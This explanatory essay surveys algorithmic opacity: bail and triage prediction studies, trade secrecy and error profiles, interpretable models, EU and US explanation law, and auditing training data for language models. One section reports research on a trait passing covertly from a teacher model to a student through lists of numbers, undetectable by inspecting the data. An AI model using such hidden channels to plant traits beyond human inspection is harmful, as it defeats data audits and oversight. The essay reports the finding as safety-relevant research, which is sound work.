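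Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent, while narrowing racial disparities. "Crime" here meant mainly failure to appear in court. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences. Even a model that Kleinberg and colleagues had trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, probably because it copied their general policy without their lapses from case to case.

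Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) took a similar approach to emergency doctors' decisions about which patients to test for a heart attack. Untested patients have no test result, so they looked at what happened to these patients next, including later heart trouble and death. Such harm does not prove that a test would have helped, so they also compared patients who arrived during shifts that tested many people with those who arrived during shifts that tested few. Doctors made mistakes in both directions. They tested patients whom their model rated as low-risk and who gained nothing from the test, and they left untested some high-risk patients who later came to harm. This seems to be partly because doctors gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. Simply ordering fewer tests would therefore reduce waste but miss more heart attacks.

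### Where judges did better

In other findings from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, the algorithm did worse than humans. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use before trial, in a setting where judges could choose only release on a signature, a small cash bail or a large one. The score's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges working alone did, and produced more false alarms about reoffending, which would have led to needlessly harsh bail.

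Angelova and colleagues (2025) examined 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation, and found that some outperformed it. Those judges were much less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although the address predicted little. People can therefore gain from using facts that a model lacks, but some rely on the wrong ones. Rambachan (2024), who used the same bail data as Kleinberg and colleagues, estimated that at least a fifth of judges make systematic prediction errors. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those errors occur gave better results than leaving everything to the judges. Whether replacing every decision would be better depended on how much weight a policymaker puts on each kind of mistake.

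The first randomised trial of such a tool in working courts covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's score followed it 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it.

None of this is good evidence about opaque models in use. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, and a judge could check the sum by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Kleinberg and colleagues used a complex bail model that combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, but its gains come from a simulation in which courts always follow its recommendations. Researchers also disagree about whether such models predict crime better than older, simpler methods. If they do not,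 courts that use them lose understanding without gaining accuracy.

### Questioning and repair

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people are opaque but still defend a double standard that requires more transparency from algorithms. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they hold that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. They argue that more transparency is feasible with machines, because engineers can examine and alter a program but nobody can do the same with a brain. They add that people who can change a system bear more responsibility for what it does. Zerilli and colleagues had written that they knew of nobody who claimed that algorithms have a greater potential for transparency than people, but Günther and Kasirzadeh do claim this.

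They illustrate it with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a wrong signal about the aircraft's angle, and the stability system pushed the nose down. Someone could say that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. Zerilli and colleagues prefer this everyday kind of explanation, but it would not help an engineer prevent another crash, because the engineer needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

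The case shows that explanations in terms of design can be indispensable, but investigators could read the design of the stability system. The claim that machines are easier to make transparent is far less certain for a network with a trillion parameters. It depends on whether better tools can reduce that kind of opacity, an open question on which Humphreys and Zednik disagree.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that everyday explanations exist for every model. An image classifier may rely on an arithmetic combination of the colours of particular pixels that matches no belief a person could put into words. A method that translates this combination into familiar terms may misdescribe what the network computed, and nobody could check the translation. Defenders of a single standard can reply that the reasons people give are simplified too. The switched photographs suggest that people accept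 some of these reasons even though they are false.

People, though, can be held accountable for their decisions. A lawyer can cross-examine an official, a court can overturn a ruling, and a bank can dismiss an officer. Zerilli and colleagues respond that punishment exists because people have motives to behave badly, and a machine has none. This overlooks the company that sells the machine, which does have such motives and which a court can fine. They argue more persuasively that appeals are a limited check, since many litigants need permission to appeal and higher courts rarely disturb a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

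Cross-examination checks a person's account of their reasons against documents and other witnesses, which nobody did in the experiment with the faces. An examiner with access to a model could instead resubmit the applicant who scored 0.794 with only the birthplace changed, and repeat this for thousands of applicants. A loan officer given the same test would remember the earlier file and might guess the purpose. The model's outputs would show whether birthplace affects the score, so it does not matter whether a language model would describe its own reasons truthfully. But the owner must allow the test or a court must order it.

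The strongest objection to London's position is Zittrain's worry that the cases in use may differ from the test cases. London answers that doctors already face this problem when they treat patients who differ from the people in a drug's trials, and that developers should test a model on several varied data sets to find out where it fails. Results for risk scores in sentencing have varied widely so far. Researchers often measure such tools by the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than one who does not, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect tool. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.42 to 0.82 across nine tools, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. They conclude that nobody can yet say with confidence how a given tool would perform outside the place where researchers studied it.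 A court could test a tool on its own past cases before relying on it, but those records would show outcomes only for the people its judges had released.

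## The view that the opacity is chosen and avoidable

The bank that refused the applicant with the score of 0.794 may be unable to explain its model because it is too complicated, or unwilling to because it is worth money. Critics argue that both situations usually result from a decision, since a lender can publish more than it does and its engineers can often build something simpler. If the critics are right, the opacity of human judgement is a poor excuse for an opaque model, because the bank could have chosen a more readable model, while a loan officer has no such choice about how their own mind works.

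Secrecy and complexity can each make an algorithm opaque without the other, so each needs separate evidence. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but apparently not complicated. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the calculation if the owner published it. By contrast, people could not follow a model with a trillion parameters even if its owner published all of them.

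### Who gains from secrecy

The law professor Frank Pasquale argued against secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015), writing that financial and internet companies collect detailed records on people while hiding how they use them. They can lock the information away, bind staff and partners to confidentiality, or bury the important parts of a disclosure in so much detail that nobody finds them. In an earlier article, Pasquale and Danielle Citron proposed that the US Federal Trade Commission should have access to credit-scoring systems that harm consumers unfairly, with audits twice a year for most of them.

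Institutions usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published system or that rivals would copy it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that both can happen but think institutions exaggerate the danger. They define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. Disclosure can cause serious gaming only if the system uses a loose stand-in for what the institution wants to know, people can change the feature it measures, the change is easy enough to be worth making, and it doesn't make them more deserving.

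A charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service could look for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, but anyone can do that in a weekend. Five years of volunteering at ten hours a week is a better measure and also harder to game, since hardly anyone will fake it. At the bank, an applicant who learns that her debts count against her may pay some of them off, but that makes her a better risk, and she cannot change her age. Some accurate measures are easy to game, however. If the police identify members of a gang by watching who enters its hideout, the method may be very accurate until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg also concede that a secret system is sometimes the best available, when its accuracy is moderate and a version that nobody could game would cost too much.

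Defenders of trade secrecy argue that companies will not invest in a model that competitors can copy. Rivals normally catch up with an invention by taking the product apart or inventing it independently, which gives the inventor time to recover the cost. But a lending model makes thousands of decisions about different people, and often only the lender can see them together. The lender may also hold the data that a rival would need, having collected it cheaply in the course of business. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the investment justifies. If a government commissioned and paid for the model, the developer has no development cost left to recover.

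Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party relies on another that knows more and has different interests. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the institutions that make important decisions as its agents. This is easy to accept for a court or a welfare office. They also include private lenders because discrimination and consumer protection laws give lenders duties to the public, though they acknowledge disagreement about how far these duties go.

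A bank's interests can differ from the public's even if nobody at the bank means any harm. Its accounts show the loans that default but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid, so it may prefer a model that refuses too many people. Police departments that bought PredPol, a program for predicting crimes, had a similar reason to tolerate false alarms. Cofone and Strandburg report that 99.4 to 99.9 per cent of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime, and argue that a department complains when the program misses a crime but not when it raises a false alarm. Secrecy then protects the bank or police department from questions about why it accepted these errors.

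Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from finding the cause of an error. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that described the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were reporting ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out how the model went so wrong. The incident does not show that secrecy caused the error. Cofone and Strandburg argue that institutions have a strong enough incentive to invoke trade secrets or gaming in bad faith that a regulator should ask for evidence before accepting either excuse, but they do not measure how often this happens.

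### A table that triggers questions

Cofone and Strandburg would start by disclosing a system's error profile, which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake for each group of people. This information helps neither cheats nor competitors. They define the mistakes from the applicant's side, so a false negative is a wrongful refusal and a false positive is a loan to someone who will default. They point out that a system with an overall error rate of 10 per cent could be 97 per cent accurate for one group and 65 per cent accurate for another. The invented figures below show how this could happen at the bank.

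| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 7,800 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 6,000 | 1,400 | 7,400 |
| Would repay but refused (false negatives) | 144 (2.4%) | 630 (45%) | 774 (10.5%) |
| Would default | 1,800 | 800 | 2,600 |
| Would default but approved (false positives) | 90 (5%) | 140 (17.5%) | 230 (8.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 97% | 65% | 90% |

An applicant in group B who would repay has a 45 per cent chance of refusal, almost 19 times the chance for a similar applicant in group A, even though the last column looks unremarkable. A competitor could not work out from this table which data the model uses, and an applicant could not learn what to change on the form. Under the proposal, the bank would have to justify the difference or, if it could not, disclose more, such as the sources of its data or the design of the model. The more sensitive details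 could be limited to an auditor, a regulator or a court.

A difference in error rates between groups does not prove that the model is badly designed. In the example, 77 per cent of group A and 64 per cent of group B would repay. When repayment rates differ, even a score that means the same thing for both groups will generally produce different error rates. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose a presumption that the bank can rebut.

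The false negatives are also hard to count, because the bank never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or estimating the rates from test data, and they would count a failure to produce any error profile against the institution. The bank could check more directly by lending to a random sample of the people the model rejects. In the example, the model rejects 1,854 people from group A and 1,290 from group B. If the bank lent to 100 of each, about 8 from group A and 49 from group B would repay. This would expose the problem, but about 143 of the 200 borrowers would default.

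Journalists at ProPublica compiled an error profile of this kind for COMPAS in 2016. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes their findings in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2020). COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61 per cent of the time, but Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk and then not reoffend. White defendants were more likely than Black defendants to be labelled lower risk and then commit other crimes.

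ProPublica also fitted its own formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that a formula can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in these data, without otherwise depending on race. Her objection does not affect the error counts, which anyone with the scores and the later arrest records can check without knowing how COMPAS works.

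### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin objects mainly to complexity. She argues that models for high-stakes decisions should be interpretable from the start, and that this need not make them less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar false positive and false negative rates on the Broward County data.

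CORELS looks for the list f that minimises

(share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than anyone has, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for Broward County in less than a minute.

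Clerical mistakes are also less likely with a short list. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries for each defendant. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A typing error could give two defendants with identical histories different scores.

The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity, because COMPAS is not a complex fitted model. A court that replaced it with the three rules would apparently lose no accuracy, but both might be less accurate than a large neural network. Rudin cites other studies in which complex and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well. She also describes a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then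 explain it. The interpretable models did as well as the black boxes. Rudin's team won a prize with an additive model, in which each input adds a separate amount to the score, and a reader can inspect each amount.

She draws a similar lesson from the New York manhole case, which Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had used to warn about models with hundreds of predictors. By her account, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models, which revealed errors in the records and false assumptions about how those records were produced. Once the team had corrected these, its most accurate models had only a few meaningful inputs.

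### Why an accurate simple model may exist

These results could be luck. Rudin gives a mathematical reason to expect more of them. Let F be the family of models that the bank is willing to consider, and f* the one with the lowest loss L. The Rashomon set contains every model f in F that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small margin. The analyst chooses it, either as a fixed amount or, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, as a percentage of the lowest loss. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in F that belong to the set.

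Suppose a model has a single weight, and any value from 3.2 to 4.4 keeps the loss within the margin. The range is more than one unit wide, so it must contain a whole number, and the bank can replace a long decimal with 4. A range from 3.2 to 3.8 would contain no whole number. With two weights, the bank is sure to find a pair of whole numbers if the acceptable values fill a square at least one unit wide. For the same guarantee with 50 weights, they must fill a box at least that wide in all 50 directions, which is a much stricter condition.

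The general argument has the same form. If every complicated model lies within a distance d of some simple model, and the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius d, then the simple model nearest the centre of the ball must also be in the set, and is therefore almost as accurate as the best model. The weak point is the assumption that simple models are spread so evenly among the complicated ones. Even where that assumption holds, the proof gives no method for finding the simple model, and the search can be very hard.

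Nobody can list every model in F, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* offers a rule of thumb. If several very different kinds of model perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon ratios are often large for tables of records in lending, health care and criminal justice. They attribute this partly to noise in the data, which affects how analysts train their models. Repayment, for example, depends partly on later illness or job loss, which no application form can record. A complicated model cannot predict these events from the form any better than a simple one.

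A large Rashomon set also weakens a bank's defence of an individual refusal. Models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about a particular applicant, and if one of them would approve her, the bank cannot say that accuracy required it to refuse her. The bank chose one model from many, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that others in the set may be fairer or rely more on features that people trust.

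### What a readable model revealed about asthma

Reading a model can reveal errors, as with the pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because intensive care had saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients.

In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network and a system of readable rules on the same patient records. By reading the rules, they discovered one that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. They could remove that rule, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the network had learned. They therefore decided against using the network, although it was their most accurate model.

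Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model that also allowed some inputs to act in pairs. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and a doctor could see the effect of asthma on a graph and correct it. This weakens part of London's argument, since the hospital would no longer have to give up much accuracy to get a readable model.

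But the doctors recognised the error because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They might miss a false pattern that seemed medically plausible, however closely they read the model, and London's trials would still be needed to find it.

### Images and language

The case for simple models is strongest when the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as income or prior offences. Images have no such columns, and even a short rule about the colour of one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist.

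Rudin suggests basing image classifiers on the way experts explain pictures to each other. One network she describes compares parts of a new photograph with parts of photographs in its training data, then adds up the similarities to reach its answer. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks have been roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. They are also more transparent, because the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. However, a neural network still computes what counts as similar, and the user cannot follow that step.

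The argument from noise also has less force here. People can usually identify a bird from a clear photograph, but no one can tell for certain from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. Fewer simple models may therefore be nearly as accurate as the best one. The gap is wider still for language. No interpretable model can hold a conversation or summarise a contract as the leading language models do, and Rudin's examples include no such model.

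Opaque methods have also improved at making predictions from tables of data. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The strongest earlier methods were also complex, so the result does not show how much worse the best interpretable model would perform on a given bank's records. In 2026, Cofone and Strandburg accepted that trade-offs between performance and explainability are well documented, but said that the loss in performance may often be small. A bank could measure the loss for its own loans by fitting both kinds of model to the same records.

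### What lenders have to explain

European discrimination law forbids lenders from using rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. The applicant must first show the disadvantage. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that someone refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. To show that it does, the applicant would need something like the table of errors above, which only the bank can compile.

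EU data protection law gives people stronger rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency could once argue that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision, but the bank knew too little about the score to explain it. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

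The 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria then held that the person is owed an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. This partly addresses a concern of Rudin's, who wrote in 2018 that it was unclear whether European law required explanations to be accurate or complete. A separate model built to explain the original, if it agrees with it in 90 per cent of cases, gives the wrong result in the other 10 per cent, and even when the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. A lender would struggle to present such a model's output as the procedure it actually applied.

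Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a further right to people seriously affected by a decision that relies on a system the Act classes as high-risk. They can ask the institution using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include most of those that score individuals' creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it.

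In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific reasons. Cofone and Strandburg contrast this with hiring and housing, where US law forbids decisions based on characteristics such as ethnicity or disability but does not require employers and landlords to disclose their criteria.

None of these laws requires a lender to use an interpretable model. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would remove much of the profit from selling secret scores, and Rudin admits that it could drive companies away if governments applied it too broadly. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods.

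Readable rules and public registers can still leave people without a remedy. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the entry for Avola in a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. Avola applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises the caseworkers who decide. It uses no neural network, and the register describes its data, its legal basis and the complaints procedure. Eight participants from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups helped map how the system works in practice. With their help, the researchers found hazards they could not have identified from the register alone, including that claimants might be unable to contest a wrongful decision.

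## Whether anyone can know what is in the training data

A company could end the secrecy about a language model's training data by publishing the data, but nobody could read all of it. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average roughly three-quarters of an English word. A training set of 15 trillion tokens therefore contains about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words in that year, so reading the whole set once would take about 375,000 person-years.

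Some recent training sets are at least twice that size. Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion tokens to pre-train its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and reading that much text would take 750,000 person-years. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), which would take 900,000 person-years to read. That is among the largest figures any developer has disclosed for a named model. Qwen3's training text is in many languages, so converting its tokens to words is less exact, and no single reader could understand it all.

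A bank's own records are much easier to survey than web text. A million past applicants with 50 entries each make 50 million entries, which would take about 20 months to read at the same pace, but a computer can count the applicants of each age in seconds. Web text has no column for age, or for whether a statement is true. The complaint that nobody knows what a model learned from is therefore much stronger for language models than for credit scores.

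### Sampling, counting and searching

Reading a random sample of the training data is quicker than reading all of it, but can miss rare documents. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for one of them at 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading 10,000 of those documents would take a little over four months. If none of them contained a patient's medical record, the upper limit on the share of documents that do would be about 3 in 10,000, the same limit as for the rate of catastrophic mistakes in a model that made none in 10,000 tests. That would still allow for some 950,000 medical records. A small number of documents can change a large model's behaviour, and the chance that the sample would include any of 100 particular documents is about 1 in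 3,000.

Computers can search an entire training dataset if someone tells them what to look for. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports 16 analyses of ten public datasets that developers had used to train models, more than 35 terabytes in all. The longest document in one dataset, The Pile, was an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, which would take a person most of a year to read. Another 7,533 documents were blank.

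To find duplicates, Elazar and colleagues reduced each document to a short code, called a hash, that is the same for identical texts. About half the documents in each of two datasets, RedPajama (text) and LAION-2B-en (image captions), were copies. The caption "Front Cover" appeared a million times. Changing one character changes the hash, so this method misses near copies. The makers of a dataset called C4 had removed its exact duplicates, but it still held large groups of pages that websites had generated from a template, such as directory entries that differed only in the phone number. Elazar and colleagues noticed these pages because unusually many documents had exactly the same length.

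The researchers searched for personal data with filters that recognise the usual form of an email address or phone number. They estimated that mC4-en, the largest of the ten datasets, contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. When they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, 92 of the email addresses were genuine, but only 66 of the phone numbers were. Among the image captions, only 7 in 100 apparent phone numbers were real. Checking matches by hand reveals false alarms, but it cannot reveal personal data that the filters missed, such as an email address spelled out in words to avoid spam.

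Filters for offensive language are even less certain, because people disagree about what counts as offensive. An automatic classifier flagged between 1 and 16.5 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, while a list of offensive terms flagged between 0.01 and 16.6 per cent. A developer who filters with a classifier is also relying on one model to select the training data for another.

Researchers can use search indexes to answer narrower questions. Like a book's index, a search index records which documents contain a given word. Elazar and colleagues used one to search four of the datasets for the questions from 82 standard tests of language models. They did not find 67 of the tests. For eight of the other 15, RedPajama contained more than half of the questions, and it contained every question in COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects.

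This finding is a problem for London's argument that, in medicine, tested accuracy can stand in for an explanation. A model may do well on test questions that were in its training data by recalling the answers, and its score would then be poor evidence of how it handles new cases. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) extended exact-match searching to 45.6 terabytes of text, again found test questions, and set up a public bulletin to track the problem as new web data arrive. Both searches look for exact wording, so they would miss paraphrased or translated test questions.

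In 2022, a German non-profit released LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Researchers at Stanford University could check the images only because the list was public. In December 2023, they reported that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. They had found many of these by comparing the images with digital fingerprints of abuse images already known to child protection organisations, a method that cannot identify new images. The non-profit withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in 2024, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one.

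### From an output back to the data

To find out by retraining how much each of a million past applicants' records contributed to one applicant's refusal, the bank's engineers would have to train a million models. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without any retraining:

ψⱼ(x) ≈ (1/n) · g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(zⱼ)

The left side is the estimated change in the loss on case x if the developers had left out training record zⱼ, one of n records. g(zⱼ) is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the loss on that record rises as that parameter increases. H describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying g(zⱼ) by the inverse of H, H⁻¹, converts it into the distance each parameter would move without the record. The parameters move further in directions where the loss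 is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply. g(x), the same kind of list for the applicant, converts those movements into a change in the loss on her case. A negative result means that the model would have done better on her case without the record.

H has a row and a column for every parameter. For the small loan network, with 15,301 parameters, H has about 234 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. For a model with a trillion parameters, it would have 10²⁴ entries. Researchers can approximate H, but they also need g(zⱼ) for every training document they want to compare, and Liu and colleagues call the method intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

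The estimate also has weaknesses that more computing power would not fix. It assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which is seldom true of large networks. It also measures each record's effect separately. If 10,000 web pages repeat the same false statement, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so each page may score close to zero even though together they caused the error. Given how much duplication Elazar and colleagues found, this could happen often.

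OLMoTrace, a program that Liu and colleagues built, needs less computation because it only looks for passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Answers in their test averaged 458 tokens, and an answer of that length contains more than 100,000 possible passages, so scanning the whole training set for each one would be impractical. Instead, they sorted every position in the training data in advance by the text that follows it. The program can then find a passage by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. For an answer of average length, it keeps the 23 or so least common passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search took 4.46 seconds on average, on a single machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage.

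OLMoTrace lets a user check a model's claim against its training data. When an OLMo model generated the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle dated from the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page and judge how reliable it was. In another case, one line of the model's solution to a mathematics competition problem appeared word for word in the training data, so it is unclear whether the model calculated the line or reproduced it from the training data.

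Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the output, or even evidence for it. The model may have learned the phrase elsewhere, or put it together from common parts. Matching also fails as soon as the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other documents shared.

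### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

All these methods assume that whatever changes a model's behaviour is visible somewhere in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported experiments in 2025 that cast doubt on this. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes them, the researchers told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a second model, the student, on the results. The lists never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes acquired the trait. It produced remarks such as "Purrfect!" and named the cat as its favourite animal.

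Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a small model from Alibaba. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Google model. Someone who searched the training data for the word "cat", or even read every list in full, would have found nothing to remove.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that reduces computation by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, developers who retrain all of a model's parameters may face less risk. The paper concentrates on models whose parameters anyone can download, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service for further training works. This makes the explanation harder to check for the GPT models, where the effect was reliable.

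The dispute matters because developers now train models on large amounts of text that other models wrote. Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, and Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* records that the dataset's makers generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it. Microsoft AI describes the data for MAI-Thinking-1 as human-generated. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, student models learned from narrow datasets produced by a teacher model with one deliberate quirk, which are very different from a mixture of trillions of tokens. But a developer who wanted to rule out such inherited traits would have to test the finished model, since inspecting the data might not reveal them.

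### What developers disclose

Few outsiders can use any of these methods on the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, using each company's main model as of May 2025. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, which had 55 new questions and stricter versions of some old ones.

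Training data was one of the areas where companies scored lowest. Five of the questions covered the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it from the description. Companies earned an average of 15 per cent of the points for these questions, and eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned none. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer gave the size of their data. Companies averaged 31 per cent on how they had acquired the data, and only IBM named the sources it had licensed. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so buyers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the test material in training.

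A company can release a model's parameters without releasing its training data. Anyone can download the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta models in the index, but on those five questions the three companies earned a point only for data size. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage openness. Commercial secrecy is another likely reason. But IBM received full marks on every question about its data, so neither reason can be decisive. This is good evidence that much of the secrecy is a choice, although IBM's model is not among the most capable and the company may have had less to lose.

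The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, and how much detail developers must give depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
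|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Web pages that the developer collected | Names of the collecting programs, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
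| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Users of the developer's services | Whether the developer used their data, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market; otherwise information about them |

Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers 25 to 250,000 person-years of reading, and the top box covers both a set of 15 trillion tokens and Qwen3's 36 trillion. Developers do not have to disclose the proportions of their sources or list individual works. A newspaper with a large website can probably find its name in the summary, but the owner of a small site may not. The Commission only recommends that developers answer when these owners ask.

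The summary is more useful for enforcing copyright than for explaining errors. If a model gives a doctor wrong advice about a rare disease, the doctor cannot learn from the summary whether the training data held ten documents on the disease or ten thousand, or whether those documents were accurate. The Commission says it balanced public access against trade secrets, and that the Act asks only for a summary. Developers must still describe how they removed illegal material, which might have prompted earlier checks on a dataset like LAION-5B.

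The EU's AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a proper summary of its training data. The office checks whether the developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether a particular work was in the data. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect.

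## Whether machines make different mistakes from people

To find out which applicants a model will misjudge, a bank would have to test it, because the bank could not predict those mistakes from even a complete summary of the training data. To find out whether the mistakes differ from human ones, the bank would also have to test loan officers on the same files. Researchers have compared models and people this way most thoroughly with pictures, and more recently with puzzles and memory tests.

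### Counting shared errors

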